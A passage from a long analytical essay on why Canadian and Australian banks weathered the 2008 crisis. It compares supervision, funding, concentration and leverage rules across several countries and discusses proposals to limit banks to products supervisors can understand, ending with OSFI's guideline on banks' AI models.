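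S&P had already decided that the 15 per cent figure was too low when it rated the notes that the councils bought. It still gave them AAA without running the model, treating them as a copy of an earlier issue. The councils invested about A$16 million and got back less than a tenth of it when the notes closed in October 2008.

The judge held S&P, ABN Amro and the adviser that sold the notes each liable for a third of the councils' losses, and rejected the argument that the councils were partly to blame. In 2014 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling against S&P and ABN Amro (Jones Day, *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals*, 2014).

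The other case concerned Grange Securities, a dealer that Lehman Brothers bought in 2007. Grange had put synthetic CDOs, which are built from insurance contracts on loans rather than the loans themselves, into councils' portfolios. Justice Rares found that Grange had misled the councils and breached its duty to them. After hearing the expert evidence, he wrote, "I am not sure that I understand fully how SCDOs work". *Shooting Fish in a Barrel* (O'Brien, 2012) quotes this passage and notes that a commercial litigation funder paid to bring the case, not the regulator. The class had 72 investors with losses of about A$250 million, according to Mondaq (2013).

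APRA was not responsible for these sales, since ASIC regulated conduct in securities markets. Australian law gave less protection to buyers it classed as sophisticated, and councils could qualify because they had a lot of money to invest. Canada's exemption for highly rated short-term paper had a similar flaw, because it treated a rating as a substitute for the buyer's own understanding. An APRA supervisor who relied on S&P's rating of the councils' notes, as PAIRS allowed, would have learned nothing useful about them.

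### Whether supervisors kept the banks' holdings small

People who credit the supervisors can reply that banks everywhere make some mistakes, and that good supervision keeps them small. NAB lost 4 per cent of its equity, while some of the world's largest banks lost most of theirs. OSFI's leverage cap and its higher capital charges for complex products made those products less profitable to hold. Dickson said that OSFI had discussed the risks with the banks, and that international regulators including OSFI had published a detailed report on complex products in 2005.

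CIBC's losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that OSFI held banks to a modest level of structured credit. If it had, the banks should have had broadly similar amounts, but one had almost none and CIBC lost two-thirds of its shareholders' money. OSFI's legal mandate also required it to take into account banks' need to compete and "take reasonable risks", which would have made it awkward to forbid a product that banks all over the world were buying.

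The reply is more plausible for Australia, where NAB's holding was modest and no big bank suffered losses on CIBC's scale. But ordinary lending was so profitable that Australian banks had a commercial reason to hold little structured credit. Laker said in 2010 that the problem was "fortunately only limited in Australia", which suggests he saw this as luck rather than APRA's doing. He also thought supervisors could never expect to be ahead of the market in new products. Neither Laker nor Dickson gave an example of ordering a bank to reduce its holdings.

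The evidence therefore suggests that supervisors mostly did not have to understand complex finance. OSFI asked sensible questions about it but still misjudged who bore the risk in the commercial paper market. It also let CIBC build up a position that the bank itself did not understand. The clearest example of someone refusing a product because it was too complicated is Clark, who ran a bank rather than supervising one.

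## Testing the explanations against other countries and later years

Canada and Australia both had plain lending, a few protected banks, active supervisors and public help, and neither had a banking crisis, so comparing the two cannot show which of these mattered. Ireland, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States each had some of these features without the others. Except for the last column, the table describes each country before 2008.

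| | Main business | Funding | Industry | Rules | Supervision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Home loans, some structured credit | Mostly deposits | Six large protected banks | Leverage cap, compulsory mortgage insurance | Principles, enforced | No failures or public capital |
| Australia | Home loans | Heavy market borrowing | Four large protected banks | Strict definition of capital | Intrusive, based on risk ratings | No failures or public capital |
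| United States | Subprime loans and structured credit | Deposits at banks, short-term borrowing at securities firms | Thousands of banks | Leverage limit for commercial banks only | Many competing agencies | Hundreds of failures, large rescue |
| Britain | Home loans, trading, structured credit | Heavy market borrowing | A few large banks, open to takeover | Close to the Basel minimum | Principles, light touch | State takeovers |
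| Ireland | Loans on property | Fast-growing foreign borrowing | Six domestic banks | Close to the Basel minimum | Principles, deferential | About €64 billion of public capital |
| Spain | Home and developer loans | Deposits and long-term bonds | Two very large banks, about 45 savings banks | Extra provisions, strict on off-balance-sheet vehicles | Resident inspectors | Big banks profitable, savings banks rescued |
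| Netherlands | Home loans, large foreign businesses | Heavy market borrowing | A few large banks | Close to the Basel minimum | Separate prudential and conduct bodies | One takeover, public capital for others |

The supervision column is the least reliable, because a supervisor looks lax once its banks have failed. Ireland's regulator, for example, had a good reputation in 2006, before the country's banks failed.

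### Ireland's plain loans

Irish banks held very little structured credit. They lent to home buyers and property developers, mostly in Ireland and Britain, and kept the loans. In a 2010 report for the Irish government, Klaus Regling and Max Watson concluded that the country had suffered an ordinary property bubble, made worse by banks that had lent too much to a few developers.

House prices in Ireland fell by about half. A state agency later bought €74 billion of property loans from the banks, paying an average of 43 cents for each euro owed. These loans were simple enough to understand without a computer model, but they could still ruin a bank. If a bank had assets of 100, capital of 5 and 20 in loans like these, selling them at that price would lose it 11.4, more than twice its capital.

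Ireland also had few banks, but it did not protect them much from competition. Bank of Scotland entered the Irish mortgage market in 1999 with lower rates, and Anglo Irish Bank grew very quickly by lending to developers. The two older leaders, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, followed Anglo into developer lending. The theory of licence value predicts that banks will take more risks when competition reduces their future profits. So Ireland shows that having few banks is not enough to prevent risky lending, but it does not count against the idea that protected banks take fewer risks.

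The Irish banks funded much of this lending by borrowing abroad. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank in 2009, calculated that their net foreign borrowing rose from 10 per cent of national output at the end of 2003 to over 60 per cent by early 2008. Australian banks also depended on foreign lenders, but they had made better loans.

Ireland is also a test of public support. In September 2008 the government guaranteed bank debts worth more than twice the country's annual output, a far larger guarantee than Australia's. This held off a run for a while but did not reduce the banks' losses, and in late 2010 the government had to borrow from the European Union and the IMF. Such a guarantee seems to work when banks are only short of cash, as Australia's were, but to be ruinous when their loans are bad.

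### Spain's inspectors

Spain had much of what people praise in Canada and Australia. The Bank of Spain supervised the banks and stationed inspectors permanently inside the largest ones. It required banks to hold capital against off-balance-sheet vehicles as if the assets were still on their books, so they had little reason to set such vehicles up. From 2000 it also made banks put aside extra provisions in good years to cover losses in bad ones.

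The rule on vehicles worked, and Spanish banks largely avoided American structured credit. The two largest, Santander and BBVA, stayed profitable. But Spain also had about 45 savings banks, which made roughly half of the country's loans. These banks lent heavily to builders and developers, and regional politicians had a say in running many of them. House prices fell by more than a third. In 2012 the state took over Bankia, a merger of seven savings banks, and Spain borrowed about €41 billion from its euro-area partners, mostly to recapitalise such lenders.

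The extra provisions were too small. When the crisis began, Spanish banks' provisions came to a little over 1 per cent of their assets, about a tenth of the loss in the Irish example above.

In May 2006 the association of Bank of Spain inspectors wrote to the economy minister to complain that the central bank's governor had been passive about the credit boom. Few documents from any country show supervisors recognising the problem so clearly and so early. The boom continued, which supports the IMF's view that the will to act is harder to develop than the ability. It also means that knowing a bank from the inside does little good unless someone senior is prepared to restrain the bank.

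Spain's large commercial banks and its savings banks had the same supervisor, rules and economy, so the difference between them must come from the lenders themselves. Santander and BBVA earned much of their profit abroad and answered to shareholders. The savings banks had no ordinary shareholders and struggled to raise new capital when they needed it.

### Britain and the Netherlands

Before the crisis, Britain, like Canada, had a few large banks that dominated the industry and a single regulator that supervised them by principles. The two countries differed in how their regulators applied those principles. Britain's Financial Services Authority had planned to leave three years between full assessments of Northern Rock, although the bank was growing fast and depended on market funding, according to the regulator's internal audit, published in 2008.

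A firmer regulator might have prevented some of Britain's bank failures. But British banks also faced takeover bids, and they earned less from ordinary lending and relied more on trading than Canadian or Australian banks, so comparing Britain with Canada cannot show how much of the difference was due to supervision.

The Netherlands is the closest match to Australia. A handful of banks dominated the market, and households had very large mortgages and put much of their savings into pension funds, so the banks had to borrow from investors. Like Australia, the Dutch separated prudential supervision from conduct supervision. Dutch homeowners mostly kept up their mortgage payments.

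The Dutch banks got into trouble because of what they did abroad. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, had joined RBS in buying ABN Amro at the top of the market. In October 2008 the Dutch state paid €16.8 billion for Fortis's Dutch businesses and put €10 billion into ING, which had invested American savers' deposits in American mortgage securities. Canada and Australia had stopped their largest banks from merging, but the Netherlands had let its banks become global. This gives some support to the view that merger policy mattered. Rabobank, a cooperative that no rival could buy, needed no public capital.

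### What larger samples show

Seven countries are too few to tell the explanations apart, so economists have looked for patterns in larger samples. In *Bank Regulation and Supervision: What Works Best?* (2004), James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine used a survey of regulators in 107 countries to score each country on its supervisors' legal powers, such as the power to suspend dividends or order a bank to set aside money for losses. They then compared the scores with how well each country's banks performed and whether it had suffered a banking crisis.

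Countries with more powerful supervisors did not tend to have more stable banks. Countries did better when they required banks to publish accurate information and gave private investors reasons to monitor them. Countries that restricted banks' activities were more likely to have had a crisis.

These results count against crediting official supervision, but they cover crises before 2004, many of them in poorer countries. The index also measures the powers supervisors have on paper, so a country whose supervisor had every power and never used it would get the top score. Admirers of OSFI and APRA say those agencies were unusual in using theirs.

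In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), René Stulz and Andrea Beltratti compared the share returns of banks with assets above $50 billion in about thirty countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with less leverage and less short-term market funding did better, as did those with lower share returns in 2006. Most differences in regulation between countries had no clear connection with bank performance, except that banks did better in countries that placed more limits on their activities.

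That exception is the opposite of what Barth and colleagues found for earlier crises. The difference may arise because losses in 2007–08 came largely from securities, which activity limits keep away from banks, while earlier crises often came from ordinary loans. That reason does not explain Canada's record, because Canada had let its banks buy the main securities dealers.

Stulz and Beltratti also found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse. This fits Bell and Hindmoor's account of bankers who took risks because investors demanded higher returns, and it suggests protection from takeover could have helped. The funding result agrees with those of Huang and Ratnovski and of Arjani and Paulin. The role of leverage is less settled, since Arjani and Paulin found that it made no significant difference. Share returns are also an imperfect measure of how a bank fared.

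### Bakir's combination argument

If no single explanation works everywhere, several causes may have protected the banks together. Bakir (2016) argues this for Australia in *How can interactions among interdependent structures, institutions, and agents inform financial stability?* Bakir sorts the causes into structures, such as a growing economy and a concentrated market; institutions, such as capital rules and the four pillars policy; and agents, meaning the bankers, supervisors and politicians who made decisions. Bakir argues that stability is more likely when all three push banks towards caution.

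Australians borrowed more than they saved, so their banks had plenty of profitable lending at home but had to raise money from foreign investors, who would charge more if a bank's credit rating fell. The four pillars policy and APRA's strict definition of capital reinforced the caution those investors demanded.

Bakir drew these links from interviews with ten people in Sydney and Melbourne in July 2010, each lasting about an hour. Bakir asked them for examples, raised one person's claims with the others, and checked the answers against official documents. Bakir then used software to record and group 30 causes that they named, and kept the themes that most interviewees endorsed. As a result, Bakir dropped two explanations from an earlier book, the effect of tax policy and Australia's lack of a leading international currency.

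The interviewees emphasised different causes. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, credited the four pillars policy. Ian Harper, an economist who had served on the Wallis inquiry, said Australia had no globalised banks and therefore "didn't catch the globalized disease". Charles Littrell of APRA was modest about his own agency and told Bakir that big banks seldom fail in a country that avoids a recession.

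Several of them stressed the lessons of the early 1990s, when reckless lending on commercial property had cost Australian banks about 5 per cent of a year's national output. Don Russell, a former Treasury official, recalled that senior bankers wanted to keep things simple because they did not understand credit default swaps. That resembles Clark's reasoning at Toronto Dominion, though it is one outsider's memory of what bankers thought.

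Eight of the ten interviewees had held senior posts at the Reserve Bank or APRA. One was Laker, and a note in the paper thanks him for "generous support and encouragement". Thanking a source is normal and does not make the findings wrong. But these people had good reason to believe that Australian institutions worked, and none of the interviewees had run one of the four large banks during the boom. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of whether supervision was intrusive and tough.

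The paper also studies only one success in depth and compares it briefly with Canada, the United States and Britain. Five protections, each present or absent, can occur in 32 combinations, and four countries can show at most four of them. Canada and Australia did not both have all five. Canada had a worse recession and Australia had far fewer deposits, so at least some of the protections must have been able to substitute for others.

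The combination argument is still useful as a warning against copying one feature of a successful system. Bakir notes that splitting supervision between a prudential and a conduct authority worked well in Australia but not in the Netherlands, and that a single integrated regulator worked in Canada and Japan but not in Britain and Germany, so the structure of supervision evidently does not decide the outcome. To test the argument properly, a researcher would have to say in advance which combinations are enough, then check countries that were not used to develop the theory.

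### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank is a later test of whether simplicity protects banks. It took deposits from technology firms and put much of the money into bonds backed by the American government or its agencies. The bonds were very unlikely to default, and few large banks have had assets that were easier to understand.

The danger was a rise in interest rates. A ten-year bond bought for $100 that pays 1.5 per cent interest falls in value to about $80 if new bonds start to pay 4 per cent. At the end of 2022 the bank held about $91 billion of bonds that it intended to keep until they matured, and their market value was about $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was almost as large as the bank's capital of $16 billion, but accounting rules allowed the bank to leave it out of its results.

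The loss would have mattered less if depositors had stayed. Well over 90 per cent of the deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, and many of the customers knew one another. When the bank announced a loss on the bonds it had sold, they withdrew their money within hours. The bank would have scored very well on Huang and Ratnovski's measure of deposit funding. Canadian deposits seem to have been stable because they came from many ordinary savers, most of them insured.

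The supervisors did not fail for lack of understanding either. The Federal Reserve reported in its 2023 review that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, including criticisms of how it managed interest-rate and funding risk. A rule limiting banks to assets their supervisors understood would have allowed this bank's assets. A Canadian bank with five-year mortgages and matching five-year deposits would have suffered much less when interest rates rose.

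### Canada in 2025 and 2026

According to the Bank of Canada's *Banks* (2026), the large Canadian banks' ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets averaged 13.7 per cent in early 2026, about two percentage points higher than before the pandemic. The banks had also increased their provisions, as a share of lending, by about 30 per cent in three years.

Canada's banking industry is as concentrated as ever, with six banks holding 94 per cent of banking assets, according to the IMF's *Canada Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025). The assessors tested the seven largest deposit-taking institutions against a severe recession in which output shrinks by 4.8 per cent over two years and property and share prices drop sharply. The core capital ratio fell by as much as 2.3 percentage points. When the assessors assumed that many more borrowers would default, it fell by a further 1.7 points,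 which would leave it near 10 per cent, still above the minimum.

Funding looks less secure. The IMF puts retail and commercial deposits at about 54 per cent of the banks' funding. In 2006 deposits were worth 65 to 71 per cent of assets at the five largest banks. The measures differ, but they suggest that Canadian banks' reliance on deposits, the feature that most clearly set them apart, has weakened. In the harshest tests of a withdrawal by wholesale lenders, the banks' liquid assets fell somewhat short of a month's outflows. The Bank of Canada names reliance on wholesale funding as a risk.

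The IMF considered OSFI's framework sound but told the agency to supervise banks more intrusively within a year, through deeper and more frequent reviews. A shortage of resources had affected OSFI's work on core areas such as credit risk, and the finance minister has to approve its budget. Many people had credited OSFI with intrusive supervision in 2008. Either it has become less intrusive since then, or it was always somewhat less intrusive than its reputation suggested.

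Canadian households owe more relative to national output than those of any other G7 country, yet they have come through a sharp rise in interest rates. Rates on most Canadian mortgages reset within five years, so people who borrowed at low rates during the pandemic had to renew at much higher ones. Lenders had checked beforehand that borrowers could afford a higher rate than the one they were paying. The Bank of Canada's *Households* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of those who renewed in the past year got a rate below the one used in that test. About 1.3 per cent of mortgage holders were more than 60 days late on some debt.

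This is the best evidence since 2008 that a simple lending rule can work. Supervisors only had to insist on a margin for error, without forecasting interest rates.

Other dangers have moved outside the banks. The Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026) reports that hedge funds buy more than 40 per cent of Canadian government bonds at auction, typically with short-term borrowing. Like the 2007 freeze in commercial paper, a sudden sell-off by these funds would start outside OSFI's view but could still reach the banks through the markets where they borrow.

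### Australia in 2026

Australian house prices had been falling for about six months by October 2026, and the Reserve Bank had raised interest rates four times that year. Fewer than 1 per cent of borrowers owed more than their homes were worth, according to The Queenslander's *‘Contained’: home price plunge no big stability risk* (2026). Reserve Bank modelling suggested that a further 20 per cent fall would raise this to only about 5 per cent of mortgages, because most owners had gained from the earlier boom. The most pessimistic mainstream forecasts put the total fall at around 13 per cent.

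The RBA's *Resilience of the Australian Financial System* (2026) puts the banks' core capital at 12.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets in December 2025. Banks considered more than 90 per cent of their non-performing housing loans well secured, meaning that selling the home should repay the whole debt. Australia also now has a leverage limit, which it lacked in 2008. Banks must hold qualifying capital of at least 3.5 per cent of assets, and this minimum is due to fall to 3.25 per cent in 2027, when one type of capital stops counting. A bank could then have assets of nearly 31 times its qualifying capital, a much looser limit than Canada's old cap of 20 times.

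APRA and the RBNZ, New Zealand's central bank and prudential supervisor, tested the two countries' banks together because Australia's major banks own the four largest banks in New Zealand (APRA and RBNZ, 2026). In this scenario, which combined a deep recession, a significant fall in property prices, a funding shock and a cyber-attack, the banks took substantial losses but kept lending. A different APRA exercise found that pension funds, which hold about a third of the financial system's assets, could put individual banks under stress by withdrawing money quickly. This weakness is similar to the one that worried the authorities in 2008.

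In Australia, APRA has limited lending to people with very high debts relative to their incomes, while the government has expanded a scheme that helps first-time buyers purchase with a 5 per cent deposit. The RBA's *Resilience of Australian Households and Businesses* (2026) reports that loans worth a high share of the home's value have increased as the scheme has expanded. Canada's government similarly loosened its mortgage insurance rules in 2006 while OSFI's rules stayed strict. In November 2026 APRA warned that high household debt could make a downturn worse (Martin 2026, *APRA flags household debt risk as housing market weakens*).

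### The missing test

Neither country's banks have faced a deep fall in house prices together with high unemployment since OSFI and APRA were created. Irish, Spanish and American banks have faced that combination. American house prices fell 26 per cent over five years, according to the investment firm Challenger. Prices in Darwin fell 27 per cent over six years from 2014, but the city is small and national banks could easily absorb the losses.

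Canada's housing downturn has partly tested these explanations. By May 2026 the price of a typical home had fallen 20 per cent from its 2022 peak, and lenders had seen no broad rise in losses. But prices had risen by nearly 60 per cent in the two years before the peak. A house that went from C$500,000 to C$800,000 would now be worth C$640,000, so an owner who bought before the pandemic would still have a large gain. Unemployment also stayed at or below about 7 per cent. Borrowers who owe more than their house is worth usually keep paying while employed, and those who lose their jobs can usually sell if the house is worth more than the loan. Banks therefore suffer large losses only when borrowers lose their jobs while owing more than their houses are worth.

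Australian house prices fell by at least 35 per cent in the depression of the 1890s and by 35 per cent in the 1930s. In 1893 more than half of the note-issuing banks suspended payments, but there was no comparable collapse in the 1930s. Chay Fisher and Christopher Kent, in the Reserve Bank paper *Two Depressions, One Banking Collapse* (1999), attributed the difference largely to the property and credit boom of the 1880s, which had left the banks much weaker. On that reasoning, two decades of rapid growth in household debt would matter more to how the banks fare in the next downturn than their survival in 2008.

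Stress tests can only partly fill the gap. The IMF estimated that under its severe scenario the probability of default would reach 0.9 per cent for uninsured Canadian mortgages and 1.4 per cent for insured ones. It advised caution because these estimates rest on a short run of data from a market where arrears have always been low. The model therefore has to predict how Canadians would behave in a housing crash using data from years without one.

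## Limiting finance to what supervisors can understand

Neither Canada nor Australia had a strict complexity limit, meaning a rule that barred banks from any business their supervisors could not assess. OSFI capped leverage and required more capital for complex products, but CIBC still bought billions of dollars of structured credit. APRA gave worse ratings to banks whose boards lacked the skills their business needed, but there is no record that it banned a class of product.

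Australia once controlled its banks more directly. *Australian Prudential Regulation Before and After the Global Financial Crisis*, by Docherty, Bird and colleagues, describes a complex system of controls that dated from the Banking Act of 1945. In the 1980s the government deregulated finance, and supervisors replaced the old system with one built around the Basel capital rules. From then on a bank could generally take more risk if it held more capital.

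Complex products seem to have been unattractive mainly because they took up balance-sheet space that banks could use for more profitable assets. Under Canada's leverage cap, a mortgage with a margin of 2 percentage points would earn far more than a top-rated CDO with a margin of 0.3 points, and nobody at the bank or at OSFI has to understand CDOs to see that. But if competition cut the mortgage margin to 0.2 points, the CDO would earn more under the same cap, so the cap's effect depended on mortgage profits that the supervisors did not create.

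The closest thing to a real limit on complexity was one bank's own choice. Clark took Toronto Dominion out of structured products partly because he thought too few people could understand them. Since the crisis, several economists and lawyers have proposed ways to make such a limit public policy.

### Approval before sale

Some critics of derivatives want regulators to approve new financial products before they are sold, as they do new medicines. Saule Omarova, an American law professor, proposed such a system in *License to Deal* (2012). A firm would have to show that a new product served an economic purpose, that the firm could manage the risks, and that the product would not endanger the financial system. American futures exchanges had to pass an economic purpose test for new contracts until Congress dropped it in 2000.

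In *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed an agency that would approve a financial product only if people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. An airline that buys a contract paying out when fuel prices rise reduces a risk it already has. Two hedge funds that take opposite sides of the same contract each take on a new risk. The agency would have to estimate which kind of user would dominate.

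The notes that ABN Amro sold to 13 councils in New South Wales would probably have failed such a test. The councils wanted a safe place for ratepayers' money, but the notes were heavily leveraged bets on the debts of large companies. An official could have seen this mismatch without running S&P's model.

Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the seller, who has to justify a product before selling it. Otherwise, a supervisor who wants to stop a product has to make the case against it while the bank is already earning money from it.

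The weakness is that the agency would probably share the beliefs of its time. In 2005 a firm applying to sell CDOs could have pointed to excellent ratings, low losses and economic theory on how such products spread risk, and the agency might well have approved them.

### Simple rules in place of models

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) argues that bank regulators should rely on simple rules, as a dog does when it catches a frisbee. The dog knows no physics but runs so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Andrew Haldane was then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and Vasileios Madouros was an economist there.

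The first Basel agreement, in 1988, had 30 pages and five risk weights. The second, in 2004, had 347 pages and let big banks use their own models to measure the risk of their assets. A large bank's models could contain several million estimated parameters. Banks typically estimated their credit models from 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle, and some market models from less than five. Models with so many parameters and so little data tend to fit chance variation rather than lasting patterns.

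Haldane and Madouros tested whether the extra detail had helped. For about 100 banks with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006, they compared the risk-weighted Basel capital ratio with the leverage ratio, which divides capital by all assets, so a ratio of 5 per cent means that assets are 20 times capital. They then ran a similar test on American banks with deposit insurance, most of them small and local.

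| | Large global banks | Insured American banks |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the sample | About 100 | About 8,500 |
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Did risk-weighted capital predict failure? | No | Yes |
| Did the leverage ratio predict failure? | Yes | No |

Among the large banks, those that failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived, while the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. The result for small banks has two possible explanations. American banks already had a leverage limit, which may have pushed some of them towards riskier assets that only the risk weights picked up. Or detailed rules may work better for banks whose business is easier to measure.

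Haldane and Madouros built a model of small-bank failure from five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquid assets. It fitted past data well. But when they estimated it from 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks less accurately than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks it did better than that assumption, but still worse than a single measure of liquid assets. Simplicity therefore seems to help even for plain banks, at least when data are scarce.

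The finding about large banks is less certain than it looks, because Arjani and Paulin found no significant difference in leverage between the banks that got into trouble and the rest. The two studies used different samples and definitions of trouble. The finding also comes from a period when most large banks outside North America had no leverage limit, and a measure may predict failure less well once it becomes a rule that banks try to get around.

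By their figures, the world's largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 per cent to be protected in the crisis, and a ratio of about 4 per cent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. The new Basel minimum was 3 per cent. Canada's cap on assets of 20 times capital corresponds to 5 per cent, on a looser definition of capital.

A leverage limit treats a bank's mortgages and CDOs the same, so supervisors' ignorance of CDOs matters less, but banks can still hold assets that supervisors don't understand. Haldane and Madouros would go further and charge banks for complexity itself. They point out that Basel II did the opposite by offering lower capital requirements to banks that adopted elaborate models.

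They also wanted supervisors to use more judgement. Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 in 2011, yet the additional regulators did not foresee the crisis. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, thought many commentators had misread the speech, some as a call for fewer examiners and others as a call to break up big banks. The speech does call for fewer supervisors, but they would be much more experienced and have a smaller rulebook. Laker wanted much the same for APRA.

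### Separating or banning activities

Governments can also bar banks from certain activities. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated American commercial banks from investment banks, was 37 pages long and lasted more than 60 years. After 2008 the United States adopted the Volcker rule, which stops banks from trading on their own account, and a British commission led by John Vickers proposed separating ordinary deposit-taking from investment banking.

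The case for a ban is strongest when nobody knows how large the losses could be. Suppose a supervisor believes that a security could lose at most 2 per cent of its value and requires $2 of capital for every $100 held. A bank with $5 billion of capital buys $20 billion of the security, which requires only $400 million of capital. If the security then loses 70 per cent of its value, the bank loses $14 billion, nearly three times its capital. If the supervisor had instead limited the holding to $1 billion, the bank could have lost no more than that, however wrong the estimate was.

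But bans need definitions, and lawyers will argue over them. The consultation paper alone for the Volcker rule had 298 pages, and Haldane and Madouros feared that such detail would bring back the old complexity. Timing also matters. Glass-Steagall came when investors valued the largest American banks at less than the book value of their equity, and the two largest, Chase National and National City, were already leaving the securities business. A ban on CDOs in 2006 would have faced far more resistance.

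Canada's experience provides little support for separating retail banking from securities dealing. Separation would have shielded CIBC's depositors from structured credit, but it would also have cut the dealer off from the branch profits that absorbed much of its losses.

### Bad loans that no buyer can find

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows why examining complex products more closely, which some people think would have let supervisors avoid the crisis, may not be enough. The argument starts from the fact that some problems are easy to set but very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding the two factors from the result takes much longer. With numbers of 1,000 digits, ordinary computers would need an impossibly long time to find the factors, though the person who did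 the multiplication already knows them.

A seller of derivatives can be in the same position. Suppose it has 1,000 groups of 100 loans each, with each group made up of similar loans, such as those made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Twenty of the groups are bad, and every loan in them will default. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each loan in the other groups has a 50% chance of default. The seller knows which groups are bad, but buyers know only that there are about 20 of them.

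The seller sorts the 100,000 loans into 1,000 pools of 100 and sells one security on each. A security pays $1 million unless more than 60 loans in its pool default. If the seller spreads the bad loans evenly, each pool has two of them, and about 28 of the 1,000 securities will probably fail.

Suppose the seller puts 20 bad loans into each of 100 pools and none into the other 900. A pool with 20 bad loans has an expected 60 defaults, which is at the threshold, so it fails almost half the time. About 46 of those 100 securities and 16 of the other 900 will probably fail, 61 or 62 in all. The loans are the same, but buyers who paid for an even spread lose about $33 million.

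Buyers can see which groups each pool draws on, so they could look for 20 groups that appear together suspiciously often. Checking every possible set would be impractical, because there are more than 10<sup>41</sup> ways to choose 20 groups out of 1,000. In an example this small, a computer could find the pattern faster by comparing the pools with one another. A seller with many more loans can make the pattern fainter, and Arora and colleagues assume that no fast method can then tell a rigged portfolio from an honest one. The assumption is unproven, but it was consistent with the best methods known when they wrote. Publishing every transaction would not help. In some versions of the model, buyers could not prove the cheating even after the losses occurred.

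Closer scrutiny therefore does not always work, because a supervisor with ten times the staff still cannot search that many combinations. The supervisor can instead inspect the seller's own files, which buyers never see, or require the seller to assign loans to pools by public lottery. Arora and colleagues also show that, at least in a simple setting, sellers could design tamper-proof derivatives.

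Regulators could also use the result to rank products by how much a seller can hide in them. Ordinary layered CDOs are less open to manipulation than the all-or-nothing securities in the example. The gap between buyers' losses is especially large for all-or-nothing CDOs built from other CDOs, where a buyer with unlimited computing power would lose almost nothing and a real buyer could lose a great deal. Regulators could base a ban on repackaging on this ranking, without supervisors having to value any particular product.

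There is no evidence that sellers did this before 2008, and Arora and colleagues say it would be hard to find. Many of the known failures were simpler. For example, by checking the historical data, S&P could have discovered that ABN Amro had understated how much the price of insurance moved.

### Where the activity goes

A limit on banks may push business to firms that have no such limit. American savers moved to money market funds when regulators held down bank deposit rates, and the trouble in Canadian commercial paper grew largely outside OSFI's authority. OSFI's *Annual Risk Outlook* (2026) puts non-bank financial firms second among its top risks, behind mortgages and other lending secured on property. MPA's *OSFI flags nonbank lending risk, warns of potential destabilizing on other lenders* reports that OSFI is concerned hedge funds and private capital firms could destabilise the banks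 in a crisis.

Moving the risk can still be worthwhile if the losses then fall on investors who chose it. Suppose a rule stops a bank from holding $20 billion of structured credit, and a hedge fund buys it with $2 billion of its own money and $18 billion borrowed from the same bank. If the securities lose 30 per cent, or $6 billion, the fund loses its $2 billion and the bank loses the other $4 billion. The rule keeps only a third of the loss away from the bank. If the bank could lend no more than $10 billion against the securities, it would lose nothing. A complexity limit therefore has to cover what a bank lends against as well as what it owns.

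Business can also move abroad or come in from abroad. Foreign banks supplied most of the credit lines behind the frozen Canadian commercial paper, so a Canadian limit on Canadian banks would not have applied to them.

### Gaming, lost products and plain losses

Banks also learn to get around simple rules. According to a speech published by the BIS, regulators gave up the first Basel agreement's broad categories because they believed banks were moving into risky assets that carried low weights. A leverage limit invites a similar response because it treats safe and risky loans alike. Haldane and Madouros answer that regulators should give leverage limits and risk-weighted capital requirements equal standing. A bank that accumulates top-rated securities to satisfy the risk weights will then hit the leverage limit, and a bank that chooses riskier loans to satisfy the leverage limit will need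 more risk-weighted capital. The two also argue that banks have even more room to game complex rules.

A crude limit could also remove products that make banks safer. Australian banks used derivatives to hedge their foreign borrowing, so a ban on all derivatives would have left them exposed when the Australian dollar fell in 2008. Securitisation can also be useful because, in theory, it lets a lender sell the safest part of its loans and keep the part that outsiders find hardest to judge. The test Posner and Weyl proposed would probably allow the currency contracts, and a limit based on understanding should too, since the contracts are fairly simple.

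Banks can also fail on loans that any supervisor could understand, as they did in Ireland. The small American banks in Haldane and Madouros's sample mostly did simple business, and 442 of them, about one in 20, failed. More than one in three of the large global banks failed, although large banks that needed government help were counted as failures. Keeping banks simple may lower the chance of failure, but they still need capital and stable funding.

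Another objection is that it would be better to train supervisors than to restrict banks. The IMF recommended new skills and training in 2010, but it also warned that oversight gets harder as the rulebook gets more complex. Some of the most useful experience also takes a long time to acquire. Haldane and Madouros put a full crisis cycle at 20 to 30 years, longer than a typical supervisor's experience, and a systemic crisis may come only once or twice a century. A regulator could start with a tight limit and raise it as supervisors gain experience, which would give banks a reason to help supervisors understand their products.

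### AI models that banks cannot fully explain

Banks now use artificial intelligence for tasks such as processing loan applications and detecting fraud, and nobody can fully explain how some of the models reach their results. OSFI and APRA have both allowed banks to use such models.

OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all banks and insurers that OSFI supervises. Each firm must keep a list of the models that carry significant risk, rate them and check the riskier ones more thoroughly. How well the firm must be able to explain a model depends on factors such as the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. A firm that uses "black box approaches" should consider alternative controls. It may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them or can justify using the model anyway. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline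 does not prohibit any particular kind of model.

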